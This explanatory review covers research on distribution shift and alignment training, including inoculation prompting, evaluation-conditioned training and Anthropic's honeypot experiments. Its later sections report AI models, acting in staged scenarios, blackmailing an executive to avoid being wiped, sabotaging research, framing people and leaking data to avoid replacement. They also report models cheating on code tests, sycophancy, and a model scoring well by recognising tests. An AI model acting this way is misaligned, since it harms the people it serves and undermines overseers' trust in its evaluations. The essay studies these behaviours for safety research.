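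The proof finds the points at which the agent switches between decisions. In one of Richens and Everitt's examples, a doctor decides whether to give pain relief to patients who may have either of two diseases, A and B, which nobody can observe directly. In our made-up numbers, pain relief for a patient without A is worth 3 if the patient has B and −1 otherwise. We want to learn $p$, the share of patients who have B once a treatment has removed A.

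1. Remove A from everyone. Pain relief is now worth $3p - (1-p) = 4p - 1$ on average. Suppose the doctor prescribes it.
2. Remove both diseases from everyone. Pain relief is worth −1, so the doctor stops prescribing it.
3. Mix the two cases, removing only A with probability $q$ and both diseases with probability $1-q$. Vary $q$ until the doctor's decision switches. At that point the two options are equally good, so $q(4p-1) - (1-q) = 0$.
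4. If the switch comes at $q = 1/2$, then $4p - 1 = 1$ and $p = 1/2$.

Repeating the procedure with A forced to be present gives the share who have B in that case. If the two shares differ, A influences B. The full proof works backwards from the payoff through longer chains of causes. An agent with some regret may switch a little too early or too late, which makes the estimates less precise and can hide weak influences.

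Richens and Everitt tried the procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments with two hidden yes-or-no variables. Even when the agent's regret could be up to 30% of the difference in payoff between its two options, the procedure found the right causal structure in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for random guessing. Instead of training networks to act as the agents, they used a program that worked out the best decision and sometimes substituted the worse one when the regret limit allowed it. So the experiment supports the claim that one can extract a causal model from a robust agent, but gives no evidence about which training methods produce such agents.

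Training on a few shifts may well not produce a causal model. The theorem requires robustness to interventions on every relevant variable, and Richens and Everitt point out that an incentive to learn a causal model does not help if the training data cannot identify it. Even unlimited examples of two variables from a single distribution generally cannot show which one causes the other. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have some causal knowledge, but do not prove it.

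A good causal model also would not give an agent good goals. The payoff function is fixed from the start, and a companion theorem shows that the same causal model is enough to find the best policy for any other payoff that depends on the same variables. Knowing how a disease spreads is as useful for causing an outbreak as for stopping one. Better knowledge of the game would not by itself have made the CoinRun agent go for the coin.

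### What gradient training learns first

Even when the data contain a stable pattern, a model trained in the ordinary way may learn an easier pattern instead. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets to measure this in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They counted a feature as simple if a boundary with few straight pieces could separate the classes. In one dataset, the first feature needed only one straight piece, while each of the others needed four. Every feature predicted the label perfectly on its own.

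The trained networks used only the simple feature. Shuffling its values between examples reduced their performance to chance, while shuffling all the other features made no difference. The networks also relied entirely on the digit in images that stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on a photograph of a car or truck. In other synthetic datasets, they used the simplest feature even when it predicted the label less well than the complex ones. Combining several networks or training on deliberately perturbed inputs could fail to fix this.

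These datasets are artificial, and natural images rarely divide so neatly into features. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, make the same point about earlier demonstrations. They define a feature rigorously and establish the bias for networks with one hidden layer, which are much shallower than those in common use.

A preference for simple rules is not always harmful, and researchers often use it to explain why neural networks generalise at all. Its effect depends on whether the simple pattern is also the stable one. Green grass is probably easier to detect than the outline of a cow, so here the preference leads the model to the less stable pattern. The invariance penalties can help if the reliability of grass varies between training domains. But if every cow in every training domain stood on grass and no camel did, the grass rule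 would make no errors in any domain, so neither IRM nor V-REx would penalise it.

### When a better score means worse generalisation

If the stable rule is less accurate in training than the shortcut, better performance under shift must come with lower in-distribution accuracy, meaning accuracy on new examples from the training distribution. Colored MNIST has this trade-off by design. Several studies of real data found that the two kinds of accuracy usually rise together, and one large study reported finding no trade-offs.

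In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) took ten networks trained from different random seeds to recognise tumours in tissue from several hospitals. They retrained the last layer of each network many times, for between one and ten passes through the data. For nearly every network, the versions with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower OOD accuracy. The differences were small, so they also trained versions that relied on deliberately varied features. The pattern was much clearer with these versions, as OOD accuracy rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a point and then fell.

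Teney and colleagues also showed how earlier studies could have missed this. When they kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the downward trend disappeared. Four of the five other datasets they tried, including the Waterbirds pictures, had similar trade-offs to varying degrees. Their explanation is that the two accuracies tend to rise together under mild shifts but can move in opposite directions under severe ones.

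Anyone who compares training methods by choosing the version with the best in-distribution score can therefore discard the model that would have done best under shift.

### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) introduced the DomainBed benchmark in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* because published methods for generalising to new domains used different networks, datasets and rules for choosing settings. They compared ordinary training on pooled data with eight specialised methods, including IRM and MLDG, on seven image datasets. They tried 20 random settings of each method for every choice of test domain and repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

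Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose among the 20 settings in three ways. The first used results on examples held back from the training domains. The second left out each training domain in turn and tested on it, which imitates a shift. The third used results on the test domain itself, which they do not consider a valid way to benchmark because nobody would have those results in practice. The table gives accuracy (%) averaged across datasets and for Colored MNIST alone.

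| Settings chosen by | Ordinary training | IRM | Best special method | Ordinary, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back training examples | 67.0 | 66.0 | 67.2 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leaving out a training domain | 63.8 | 62.9 | 64.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Test-domain results | 68.9 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

(The Colored MNIST scores average over using each of the three domains as the test, so they are not comparable with the 17.1% and 66.9% above.)

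No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the settings were chosen. Krueger and colleagues later ran V-REx on four of the datasets and found similarly small differences from ordinary training, between −0.8 and +0.5 points.

Ordinary training did so well partly because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz gave it a larger network, varied the training images and tuned it carefully. On the PACS images, ordinary training scored 85.7%, compared with 67.24% for pooled training in the original MLDG study, which used an older network. That improvement is several times larger than any gain from MLDG. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that better networks and tuning might also help other methods, and say their result doesn't refute earlier work.

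Choosing by test results raised IRM's score on Colored MNIST from 51.8% to 70.2%. Held-back training examples have the same misleading colours as the rest, so someone who picks $\lambda$ by accuracy on them will tend to pick a value at which the penalty does nothing. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) also attributes much of the gap between the two ways of choosing to spurious correlations in the validation data.

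DomainBed's rules seem to have hidden a benefit of the special methods on Colored MNIST, but not on the other datasets. Averaged over the other six, IRM scores 69.0% and ordinary training 70.7%, even when test results determine the settings for both.

A better defence of IRM is that it may have had little to correct in those six datasets. It is designed for links between features and labels that change from one domain to another, but these domains differ mainly in how the images look, and probably not in how an image relates to its label. A fairer test would use real data in which such a link changes.

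### A test on text from 2026

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) extended DomainBed to text and ran a test of this kind. Each of their main datasets combines two sources, such as clinical notes from different places, and the task is to detect drug abuse, mortality or hate speech. They sampled the training data so that a positive label was about four times as common in one source as in the other, then reversed the imbalance in the test data. A model that identifies the source and predicts the label from that source's base rate will do well in training and badly in the test.

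The measure was worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on whichever group of examples a model handles worst. Averaged over the three datasets, ordinary training scored 0.57 and IRM 0.59, a difference no larger than the typical variation between runs with different random seeds. The other methods that try to learn invariant features also gave small and inconsistent gains.

Stopping ordinary training at the point with the best test results did not solve the problem either, because OOD accuracy stayed far below in-distribution accuracy throughout training. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, choosing settings by test results was enough to make IRM look much better.

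The best approach was to rebalance the data so that the source no longer predicted the label. Repeating examples from the rarer combinations of source and label gave a score of 0.64, and discarding examples from the more common ones gave 0.65. Further tests with sex, race or genre in place of the source gave broadly similar results.

This single comparison used only two sources and two labels at a time, and it did not include V-REx. Still, it tested invariance methods on the kind of shift they are meant for, and changing the data worked better than adding a penalty. Randomly placing the coins in CoinRun similarly made the shortcut a poor guide during training. But rebalancing requires developers to know which feature is misleading and to have examples of every combination. Tan and colleagues warn that with hundreds of rare categories, such as unusual illnesses or medicines, the rarest category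 would limit the amount of usable data.

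## Telling a model during training how it will be judged

Developers can also describe what they know about a distribution shift in a language model's training data, such as which feature is misleading or what standard a later judge will apply. This can help only if the model applies what it has read to cases where its training examples support a different answer.

### Statements against examples

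In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B Chat, a small chat model, on examples and statements that conflicted. In the example conversations, the assistant gave advice about broken objects, such as chairs, but refused to give any about ailing body parts, such as ears. The training data also included separate statements that the assistant should answer questions about certain other body parts, which never came up in the conversations. The pattern in the conversations suggested that it should refuse those questions too.

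The examples mostly determined the model's answers. On average, the statements shifted the odds of an answer starting with "Sure" rather than "Sorry" by a factor of about 1.8 in the stated direction, which would turn a 1% chance of helping into just under 2%. (Meinke and Evans give 3%, but their measured shift of 0.58 in the natural logarithm of the odds gives the lower figure.) The effect was statistically significant but too small to be of much practical use.

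In a second task, models wrote profiles of schoolteachers. In the examples, about 80% of teachers in European countries were men and 80% of those in African countries were women, or the reverse in some runs. Separate statements described countries missing from the examples, for instance that nearly all teachers in Italy were women. These shifted the odds by a factor of 1.4 in the smallest GPT-3 model and 1.7 in the largest, which has over 400 times as many parameters. The largest shift, 4.3, was in Llama-2 7B, so size alone didn't predict the effect.

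A model could get this result by linking "Italy" with "female" because the two words had appeared together. To check, Meinke and Evans replaced "female" with words such as "women", and in another test asked about capital cities instead of countries. The factor for the largest GPT-3 model was still about 1.4 in both tests, which is hard to explain by word matching.

These models are old, so their weak response may be poor evidence about current ones. But the experiments showed that a description of a situation can change how a model behaves in it, even without any examples. Developers who train a model on documents about the values it should have are hoping for the same effect.

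### Labelling each example with its judge

The models in these experiments had little reason to use the statements, since they could get the training conversations right without them. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (ECT) supplies a reason by making the right answer depend on the text. It works like this:

1. Choose several standards of judgement that are feasible to apply in training, even if none is the standard you want.
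2. Add an evaluation label to each training prompt that accurately describes the standard applied to that example.
3. Train as usual, on sample answers or on rewards. The model now does better if it reads the label.
4. After training, use a label that describes a stricter standard, which the model has never seen.

The method assumes that accurately describing how you judge answers is easier than judging them as you would like to. It also assumes that the model has already learned enough to infer what a better judge would want.

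The forum post *Teaching Models to Dream of Better Monitors through Evaluation Conditioned Training* reported the first results. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on about 1,900 short news articles, each written with one of four political slants from strong left to strong right. One copy saw no labels, one saw the correct label for each article, and one saw randomly shuffled labels. At test time, the two models trained with labels received a new label describing an unbiased evaluator.

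The correctly labelled model's bias score, assigned by another language model, was 53.9% lower than the unlabelled model's and 41.8% lower than the shuffled model's. These percentages imply that the shuffled model was about 21% less biased than the unlabelled one. So the "unbiased" label in the test prompt accounted for some of the reduction in bias by itself, but accurate labels in training accounted for more.

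The later paper repeated the test with Llama 3.1 8B and five random seeds, but this time measured whether the model treated requests from opposite political sides alike. It also reported a test of sycophancy, here meaning the tendency to endorse a user's wrong answer.

| | No label | Shuffled labels | ECT | Untouched model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even-handed responses | 49.8% | 49.4% | 64.8% | 82.0% |
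| Refusals | 3.8% | 3.5% | 0.5% | 8.7% |
| Wrong sums endorsed | 47.9% | 47.6% | 21.6% | 47.4% |

Shuffling the labels made no difference this time, so the ECT gains came from the link between label and answer. But the judge was a close relative of the model that wrote the training answers and may have favoured that model's style. The paper treats the even-handedness results as "directional" for this reason.

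A bigger problem, shown in the last column, is that the untouched model was already more even-handed than any of the fine-tuned ones. Training on slanted answers lowered its score by 32 points, and ECT recovered 15 of them. The untouched model in the news-article test had also done well, passing the objectivity check 97.5% of the time under the unbiased label. ECT may therefore have restored an ability that fine-tuning had damaged, which is easier than creating one.

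The researchers accepted this when a commenter raised it. They had deliberately exaggerated the bias to represent a developer who has only biased articles to train on. They also pointed out that any demonstration has this weakness, because checking the result requires the data or judgement that the developer is assumed to lack.

### What the arithmetic test adds

The restored-ability objection doesn't apply to the sycophancy test, because the untouched model did as badly there as the baselines. Each prompt gave a one-digit sum and a user's proposed answer, and Qwen2.5-7B had to say whether the answer was correct. Rejecting a wrong answer earned a reward of 1. Endorsing it earned $s$, the judge's "suggestibility", which varied between 0.5 and 1.5 in training. The label gave $s$ as a percentage, from 33% to 100% in training, and the test used a label of 0%.

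Since $s$ averages 1, a model without labels gets the same average reward for endorsing wrong answers as for rejecting them. A model with accurate labels can do better by rejecting wrong answers whenever $s$ is below 1, which is half of the training range. So training had already rewarded honesty at labels between 33% and 67%, and at 0% the model only had to keep doing the same thing. This is a much smaller extrapolation than acting on a standard that nobody could reward.

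The forum post acknowledges that this test is a poor way to show an advantage over training on only the strictest part of the data. Neither experiment includes that comparison. The researchers also chose which version of the model to keep by checking performance at a label of 17%, within the range they had withheld from training, so the test was not strictly held out.

The result was also unstable. Three of the nine ECT runs stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. If those three stayed near 47%, the other six must have averaged about 9%, so the method seems to work either well or hardly at all. In the earlier version, the method needed careful tuning, and even putting the label in bold helped.

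The commenter who raised the restored-ability objection also asked whether the political test was really extrapolation, because "unbiased" lies between left and right. The researchers replied that they were interpolating between political positions but extrapolating from more bias to less. That description seems fair, though a model could make some progress on the test by blending the styles it had learned for the two sides.

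### Will the model believe the label?

ECT's promised benefit depends on a label that describes a judge who doesn't exist. A model could learn to treat each label as describing a real grading process, and then disbelieve a label that describes an impossibly good one, which the researchers call "rolling to disbelieve". They reply that a label only has to give the model information about something it was unsure of, and that a model will rely on the label more when it has little other information. They remain uncertain and think the problem deserves more work.

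The experiments hardly test whether a model will believe what it is told about its judge. A small model checking one-digit sums has no obvious reason to doubt that its judge's suggestibility is 0%. A more capable model might have learned a good deal about how its developers actually grade, including what they can't check.

Labels can also be inaccurate, and a model might exploit the difference between a label and the real standard. The researchers accept this too, but say that a method can be useful without solving alignment. For example, they say even a modest improvement would matter in an early AI system that helps develop better alignment methods.

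The same commenter worried that learning what each judge rewards could make a model better at exploiting weak judges. The sycophancy results fit this, since the ECT model endorsed more wrong answers as its labels described more suggestible judges, as its rewards had trained it to do. According to the paper's ethics statement, someone could use the method to optimise behaviour under weak oversight while hidden failures persist. Like any training whose rewards differ between recognisable settings, ECT makes good behaviour depend on which setting the model thinks it is in.

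### Asking for the fault during training

In inoculation prompting, developers ask for the unwanted behaviour during training and drop the request afterwards, which is nearly the opposite of describing a better standard for later use. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained a model on code that passes only the test supplied with a problem, with an instruction in every prompt to write such code. When they later removed the instruction, the model cheated less than one trained on the same code with ordinary prompts.

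Their explanation is that training changes a model only where its answers differ from the data. If the prompt already makes the model cheat, it has little more to learn from the cheating in the data.

One of their experiments resembles the problem of cows on grass. They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training set, every review that mentioned ambiance had a score of 3 or 4, and every other review had a score of 0, 1 or 2. The test set reversed this relationship, so a model that relied on mentions of ambiance would do badly.

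Wichers and colleagues tried six inoculation prompts, averaging each result over at least ten training runs. One prompt was "Reviews with the ambiance category have higher sentiment than other reviews." With the best prompt, the model regained most of the accuracy it had lost from training on the misleading reviews. Warning the model only at test time that scores could be anywhere from 0 to 4, whatever the category, made little difference.

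Prompts that named food or shoe size instead of ambiance did much worse. Across all the prompts, including neutral and irrelevant ones, the more a prompt made the untrained model rely on ambiance, the better the final model did without the prompt, with a correlation of 0.90. In three other settings, which tested for cheating on code tests, sycophancy and toxic replies, the correlation was between 0.57 and 0.69.

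These prompts require someone to know the spurious feature, just as rebalancing the data does. In *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword*, Setlur, Garg and colleagues (2024) found that large pretrained models were no more robust to spurious features than ordinarily trained ones, but could accurately identify the value of such a feature in each example when prompted. They used these values to train a classifier that performed evenly across combinations of feature and label. On five image and text tasks, it nearly matched a method that relied on human labels for the feature. This saves most of the labelling, but someone still has to suspect a feature, such as the background, before prompting a model to identify it.

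Inoculation has practical limits too. In the sycophancy setting, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked much better than the same sentence with "Respond" in place of "Behave". Longer training sometimes weakened the effect, and two of six models became more willing to misbehave when asked to. Wichers and colleagues tested only fine-tuning on fixed examples. According to a later post, *we should study the analogy between inoculation prompting*, Anthropic uses the technique in production reinforcement learning, but it usually doesn't remove cheating completely.

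### How much of the gain comes from changing the prompt

An inoculated model is trained with one kind of prompt and tested with another, and that change alone could reduce an unwanted behaviour. If every training example starts with the same sentence, the model may partly tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence says. Removing it at test time would then weaken both wanted and unwanted behaviours.

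Wichers and colleagues offer a simple model that makes the problem clear. Let $b$ be how strongly the untrained model shows some behaviour under the training prompt, and $d$ how strongly the training data show it. Training under that prompt changes the behaviour by $d-b$. If a share $k$ of this change carries over to ordinary prompts, then

$$\text{change under ordinary prompts} = k\,(d-b).$$

Suppose the training data show both an unwanted habit and a wanted skill at level 90 on a scale from 0 to 100. Before training, the model shows each at level 10 under ordinary prompts, and the inoculation prompt raises the habit to 70 but leaves the skill at 10.

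| | Before training | After ordinary training | After inoculation, $k=1$ | After inoculation, $k=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unwanted habit | 10 | 90 | 30 | 20 |
| Wanted skill | 10 | 90 | 90 | 50 |

With $k=1$, the inoculation is selective. With $k=0.5$, someone who measures only the habit would see an even better result, but half of what the model learned about the skill hasn't carried over. Wichers and colleagues estimated $k$ in a test of tone and style traits such as playfulness and brevity. They found it consistently close to 1, though lower for large changes.

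*Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* reports less encouraging results from seven set-ups based on earlier studies. The researchers trained models with irrelevant sentences, such as a statement that Venus spins clockwise, then tested them without those sentences. The irrelevant sentences moderately or strongly suppressed some trait in seven of nine cases, counting two variants of the set-ups. In a few experiments, they had a significant fraction of the effect of real inoculation prompts, at most equalling it.

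In one set-up, researchers trained a model on answers that were both playful and in French, but wanted it to keep only the French. Using the same request for playfulness throughout the training data suppressed both traits. When the researchers worded the request in thousands of different ways, most of the French came back and the playfulness rose only slightly. In most other set-ups, however, rewording also brought back the unwanted trait.

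These results also qualify a well-known demonstration. In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Daniel Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers in capitalised Spanish with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." When tested without the instruction, the model answered in English but still used capitals. In the replication, a fixed prompt of this kind reduced both traits.

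Most data points in the replications each come from a single training run, so the exact effect sizes are uncertain. The researchers think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly suppresses the trait it targets, but that part of the reported gain is an artefact of the changed prompt. They think the size of that part depends heavily on the set-up.

The restaurant result holds up fairly well against this criticism. Sentences about food and shoe size changed the prompt just as much but helped far less. The inoculated model also did much better than the untrained one on the reversed reviews. If its training only took effect when the inoculation sentence was in the prompt, the two models should have scored about the same.

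The result of ECT's political test is more open to doubt. The shuffled-label control shows that accurate labels matter, but not why. A model trained with accurate labels could learn to be slanted only under the four labels used in training, and return to its original behaviour under any new one. It would then become more even-handed without having learned what an unbiased judge wants. A model trained with shuffled labels can't do this, because its labels don't indicate which slant to use. Testing the trained model with an unfamiliar label unrelated to fairness would help separate the two explanations. A return to the original behaviour can't explain the arithmetic result, because the model would then have endorsed about 47% of wrong answers. The rewards for honesty at labels below 67% offer an explanation for that result.

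After inoculation, an unwanted trait can also be easier to bring out than an ordinary test suggests. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, report that prompts which don't directly ask for the unwanted trait can still bring it out, and that the wanted trait weakens under ordinary prompts. They attribute this to adding the same request to every training example, which doesn't show the model when each trait should appear.

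### Prompts that push against the data

Recontextualisation extends inoculation to training in which the model produces its own answers. Developers have the model answer under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it on that answer paired with a more permissive prompt. Training on good answers this way teaches the model to behave well even when the prompt permits misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues cite concurrent work in which this kind of prompt change reduced cheating during reinforcement learning.

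Window-shifting training takes good examples and adds prompts that ask for the opposite behaviour. If the answers in the data are honest but the prompt invites dishonesty, $b$ is low and $d$ is high, so the equation above predicts a large move towards honesty. Asking for honesty at test time should then move the model further.

Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh, in *Research note on window shifting training*, mainly tested the idea on answer length, which is easy to measure. The average shift was what they expected. When the training answers were a quarter of the length the prompt would normally produce, GPT-4.1's later answers became about half as long. On a logarithmic scale, that is a $k$ of about a half, well below the value Wichers and colleagues found for tone and style.

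But the method didn't help where Nishimura-Gasparian and Parikh most wanted it to. When they asked for the shortest answers they could get, window shifting cut the length by 19.0%, while ordinary fine-tuning on the same short answers cut it by 20.1%. Training on answers that contradicted the prompt had made the model worse at following instructions about length. In the most extreme case, a measure of how much its answers varied with the requested length fell from 0.81 to 0.29. In a separate test on cheating at coding problems, all the training prompts led to similar results. The researchers have stopped working on the method, although they think something like it could still succeed.

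### Telling a model that its test will be different

A simpler idea is to tell a model during training that its test will come from a different distribution. No published experiment seems to have tested this directly. ECT comes closest, but its labels describe the judge, not the kind of cases the model will face.

The results above give some reason to think that a fixed warning would help little. Suppose every training prompt for the cow classifier ended with "the test will use different backgrounds". The grass rule would still be right for 95% of the training pictures, and the warning would be the same for all of them, so using the warning would not reduce the training error. Using ECT's labels did help the model earn reward, because the rewarded answer changed with the label.

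A warning might still work by drawing on what the model has already learned, so that it relies less on grass from the start. But training would still reward using grass, and a model that started out relying on it less would have more to learn from the pictures. Training could then teach it to use grass despite the warning. This is the reverse of inoculation, and in the length experiments, prompts that went against the training data tended to make the trained model follow the data more strongly. It might therefore work better to tell the model during training that grass predicts the answer in these particular pictures, and then remove that sentence for the test.

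This prediction comes from small models and simple tasks, and a capable model might respond quite differently to a general warning. To test it directly, researchers could use the restaurant reviews to train one model with a true warning about the test, one with an irrelevant sentence and one with neither. They would then test each on the reversed reviews, with and without its sentence. A further version could vary the warning, with some batches of reviews keeping the link between ambiance and score and others breaking it, so that using the warning would help the model during training.

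## Training on test-like scenarios compared with training far from them

Developers can prepare a model for situations its training examples don't cover by putting a warning in the prompt, but they more often try to choose better examples. If a model misbehaves on a test, they can train it on situations much like the test, or on quite different ones in the hope that good behaviour carries over.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Training on the set least like the test produced test results as good as training on a test-like set 28 times larger, and better results on a wider audit. Two other studies also found that good behaviour carried over to situations very different from the training data, but an experiment at OpenAI found that the effect of a related method faded quickly.

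### The blackmail tests

A honeypot evaluation tests whether a model will misbehave by staging a scenario in which it appears to have the chance. In one of Anthropic's, the model handles a company's email and has a goal such as serving American interests. It reads that an executive called Kyle is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Two other honeypots test whether the model will sabotage research and whether it will frame someone for a crime.

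Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time, averaged over the three. Anthropic finished pretraining the model (the first stage, in which it learns from a huge amount of text) before publishing the blackmail scenario, so that text could not have included the scenario.

Kutasov and colleagues think the main cause was a gap in safety training. Nearly all of it consisted of chats in which the model had no tools and only answered a user. They suggest that in an unfamiliar setting the model falls back on what pretraining taught it to expect from an AI in that kind of story, and AIs in science fiction often behave badly. In a version of the sabotage test, Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

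### Near copies of the test

The researchers first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios with the same structure as the honeypots, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to achieve it. They fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses, filtered to include only those in which the model turned down the unethical option. Although every example showed the right action in a situation very like the test, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

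They then generated responses with an added instruction, such as one telling the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents and leave final decisions to humans, and removed the instruction before training. In these responses, the model still declined to misbehave, but it put more effort into explaining its ethical obligations. Training on the best set of this kind reduced misbehaviour to about 3%, and nearly tripling the amount of data reduced it to about 1%.

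The researchers had turned off the model's private reasoning for these datasets, so the explanations were part of the visible answer. The model was therefore trained on examples of how to justify a choice as well as what to choose.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

In the training set least like the tests, the user faces the dilemma. They could achieve a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around some form of oversight. The model gives advice, but it has no tools and takes no action itself.

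In one randomly chosen example, a user designs cybersecurity for a power grid. Automated defences need human approval before they can affect more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user asks what the limit should be. The model discusses faster approval and a tiered system, but declines to name a number because the people responsible for the grid should decide.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens (words or parts of words) | Misbehaviour on the honeypots |
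|---|---|---|
| No extra training | – | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, good actions with ethical reasons | about 29 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | about 1% |

The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude drafted each scenario, revised it, and answered it with an added instruction to follow Anthropic's constitution, a document describing how Claude should behave and why. Claude then reread the conversation alongside the relevant part of the constitution and rewrote the answer to follow that part more closely. Misbehaviour was 19% when this last step was skipped, only slightly better than with no extra training, but 2% when the scenarios were not revised, which is within the margin of error of the full method.

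The test-like responses had an added instruction but did not get the final rewriting, so it is hard to credit the result to distance from the test. Without rewriting, training on the test-like set led to much less misbehaviour (3% against 19%), but that set was also about ten times larger. A cleaner experiment would rewrite both sets in the same way and match their sizes.

The advice also resembled the honeypots more in substance than in form. To generate it, the researchers first described the behaviour that worried them, a willingness to take extreme action to advance the model's own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles from the constitution. The power-grid example is about how much an automated system should do without human approval, which is close to the question of whether an AI should accept a decision to wipe it.

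Still, advising a user is very different from acting alone with access to email. The result shows that what a model learns in one of these settings can affect its behaviour in the other, as long as the training answers are good enough.

### When a good score becomes weaker evidence

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an older version of Anthropic's automated alignment assessment, which looks for a broader range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best in the assessment's overall category for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on 30 million and 85 million tokens of honeypots. The researchers say that training directly on test-like scenarios did not reduce misalignment on these held-out measures.

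Anthropic's released models show a similar pattern. Only Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 were trained on the synthetic honeypots. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations unlike its training. The models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments are better evidence. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* attributes Sonnet 4.5's perfect score on misalignment tests to the model recognising when it was being tested.

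A made-up example shows how training can improve a score but make it less useful. Suppose half of a company's candidate models are sound and half have a broad fault. A sound model has a 90% chance of passing the blackmail test, and a faulty one has a 10% chance. If a model passes, the probability that it is sound rises from 50% to 90%.

Now suppose the company trains every candidate on near copies of the test. This raises the pass rate to 98% for sound models and 90% for faulty ones, without repairing the broad fault. A pass now raises the probability that a model is sound only to 52%. The scores are better, but they provide almost none of the information they used to. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of May and June* reaches much the same conclusion from the Anthropic results.

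Direct training on the tested behaviour may still be all that developers need if the fault is narrow, such as giving in to one particular trick for getting around safety rules. Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible in such cases. They object to it here because they treat blackmail as a symptom of a much broader problem.

### Teaching the reasons before the examples

The researchers extended the idea of teaching reasons by training models on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. Claude wrote most of these in the style of text that might appear in pretraining data, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts. The best results from this method came from a large dataset that emphasised positive stories, which reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Even 14 million tokens of stories that were not specifically about blackmail reduced misbehaviour on the honeypots.

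A model can learn what a document says without acting on it. Kutasov and colleagues found that models that remembered the constitution better also tended to blackmail less, so the documents seem to have affected more than recall. But the models still answered differently when asked what "you" believe than when asked what Claude believes, and that difference remained in Claude Opus 4.5.

The advantage from the documents persisted throughout further training. The researchers took four versions of a smaller model, one trained without the documents and three with them, and gave each reinforcement learning aimed at making it less harmful.

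Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested more directly how documents can change what a model learns from later examples. A model specification, or spec, is a document describing how a model should behave, and Anthropic's constitution is one. Midtraining takes place between pretraining and fine-tuning. Their method works as follows:

1. Write a spec that explains the intended behaviour and the reasons for it.
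2. Generate many documents that discuss the spec, and train the pretrained model on them.
3. Fine-tune the model on conversations that show the intended behaviour.

In their simplest experiment, the fine-tuning examples had the model prefer some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The examples fit all three explanations, much as the original CoinRun levels fit both going for the coin and going to the end of the level.

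Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that attributed the cheese preferences to affordability, and another on documents that attributed them to a liking for America. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese data. Afterwards, the first copy preferred more affordable options in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to questions about politics and culture. Copies trained only on the documents showed these preferences more weakly.

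In Meinke and Evans's experiments, statements had only a small effect when they conflicted with the training examples. Here both explanations fitted the examples perfectly, so the documents only had to shift the model towards one of them. This is a more favourable situation, and perhaps a common one, since a finite set of good actions usually fits more than one motive.

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. Their test put a model in charge of company email, let it discover that it might be replaced, and gave it chances to leak data or endanger an employee. Each fine-tuning conversation was a single question and answer, with no tools.

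| | Original misbehaviour | Fine-tuning on answers with written reasoning | Spec documents, then fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 54% | 14% | 7% |

Neither the documents nor the fine-tuning alone came close to the combined result. Adding the documents also let fine-tuning reach the same results with 10 to 60 times fewer examples, depending on the model and type of answer. But when Qwen3-32B had enough examples with written reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched the combination. Misbehaviour was then almost absent with or without the documents, so the test could no longer show a difference.

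As with Anthropic's advice, the training was far from the test in form but close in subject. The spec discussed self-preservation at length, including how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. It is less clear how much the documents would help with a danger the spec's writers had not thought of.

Li and colleagues also compared versions of a spec that shared the same five rules. One version added explanations of the values behind the rules, and another of the same length added more detailed rules. Both additions improved behaviour, but the explanations did more to stop models from reinterpreting a safety rule to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20% to 2% with the explanations and to 12% with the extra rules. This fits Anthropic's finding that good reasons in the training data can matter more than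 good actions alone.

### Rewarding good behaviour directly

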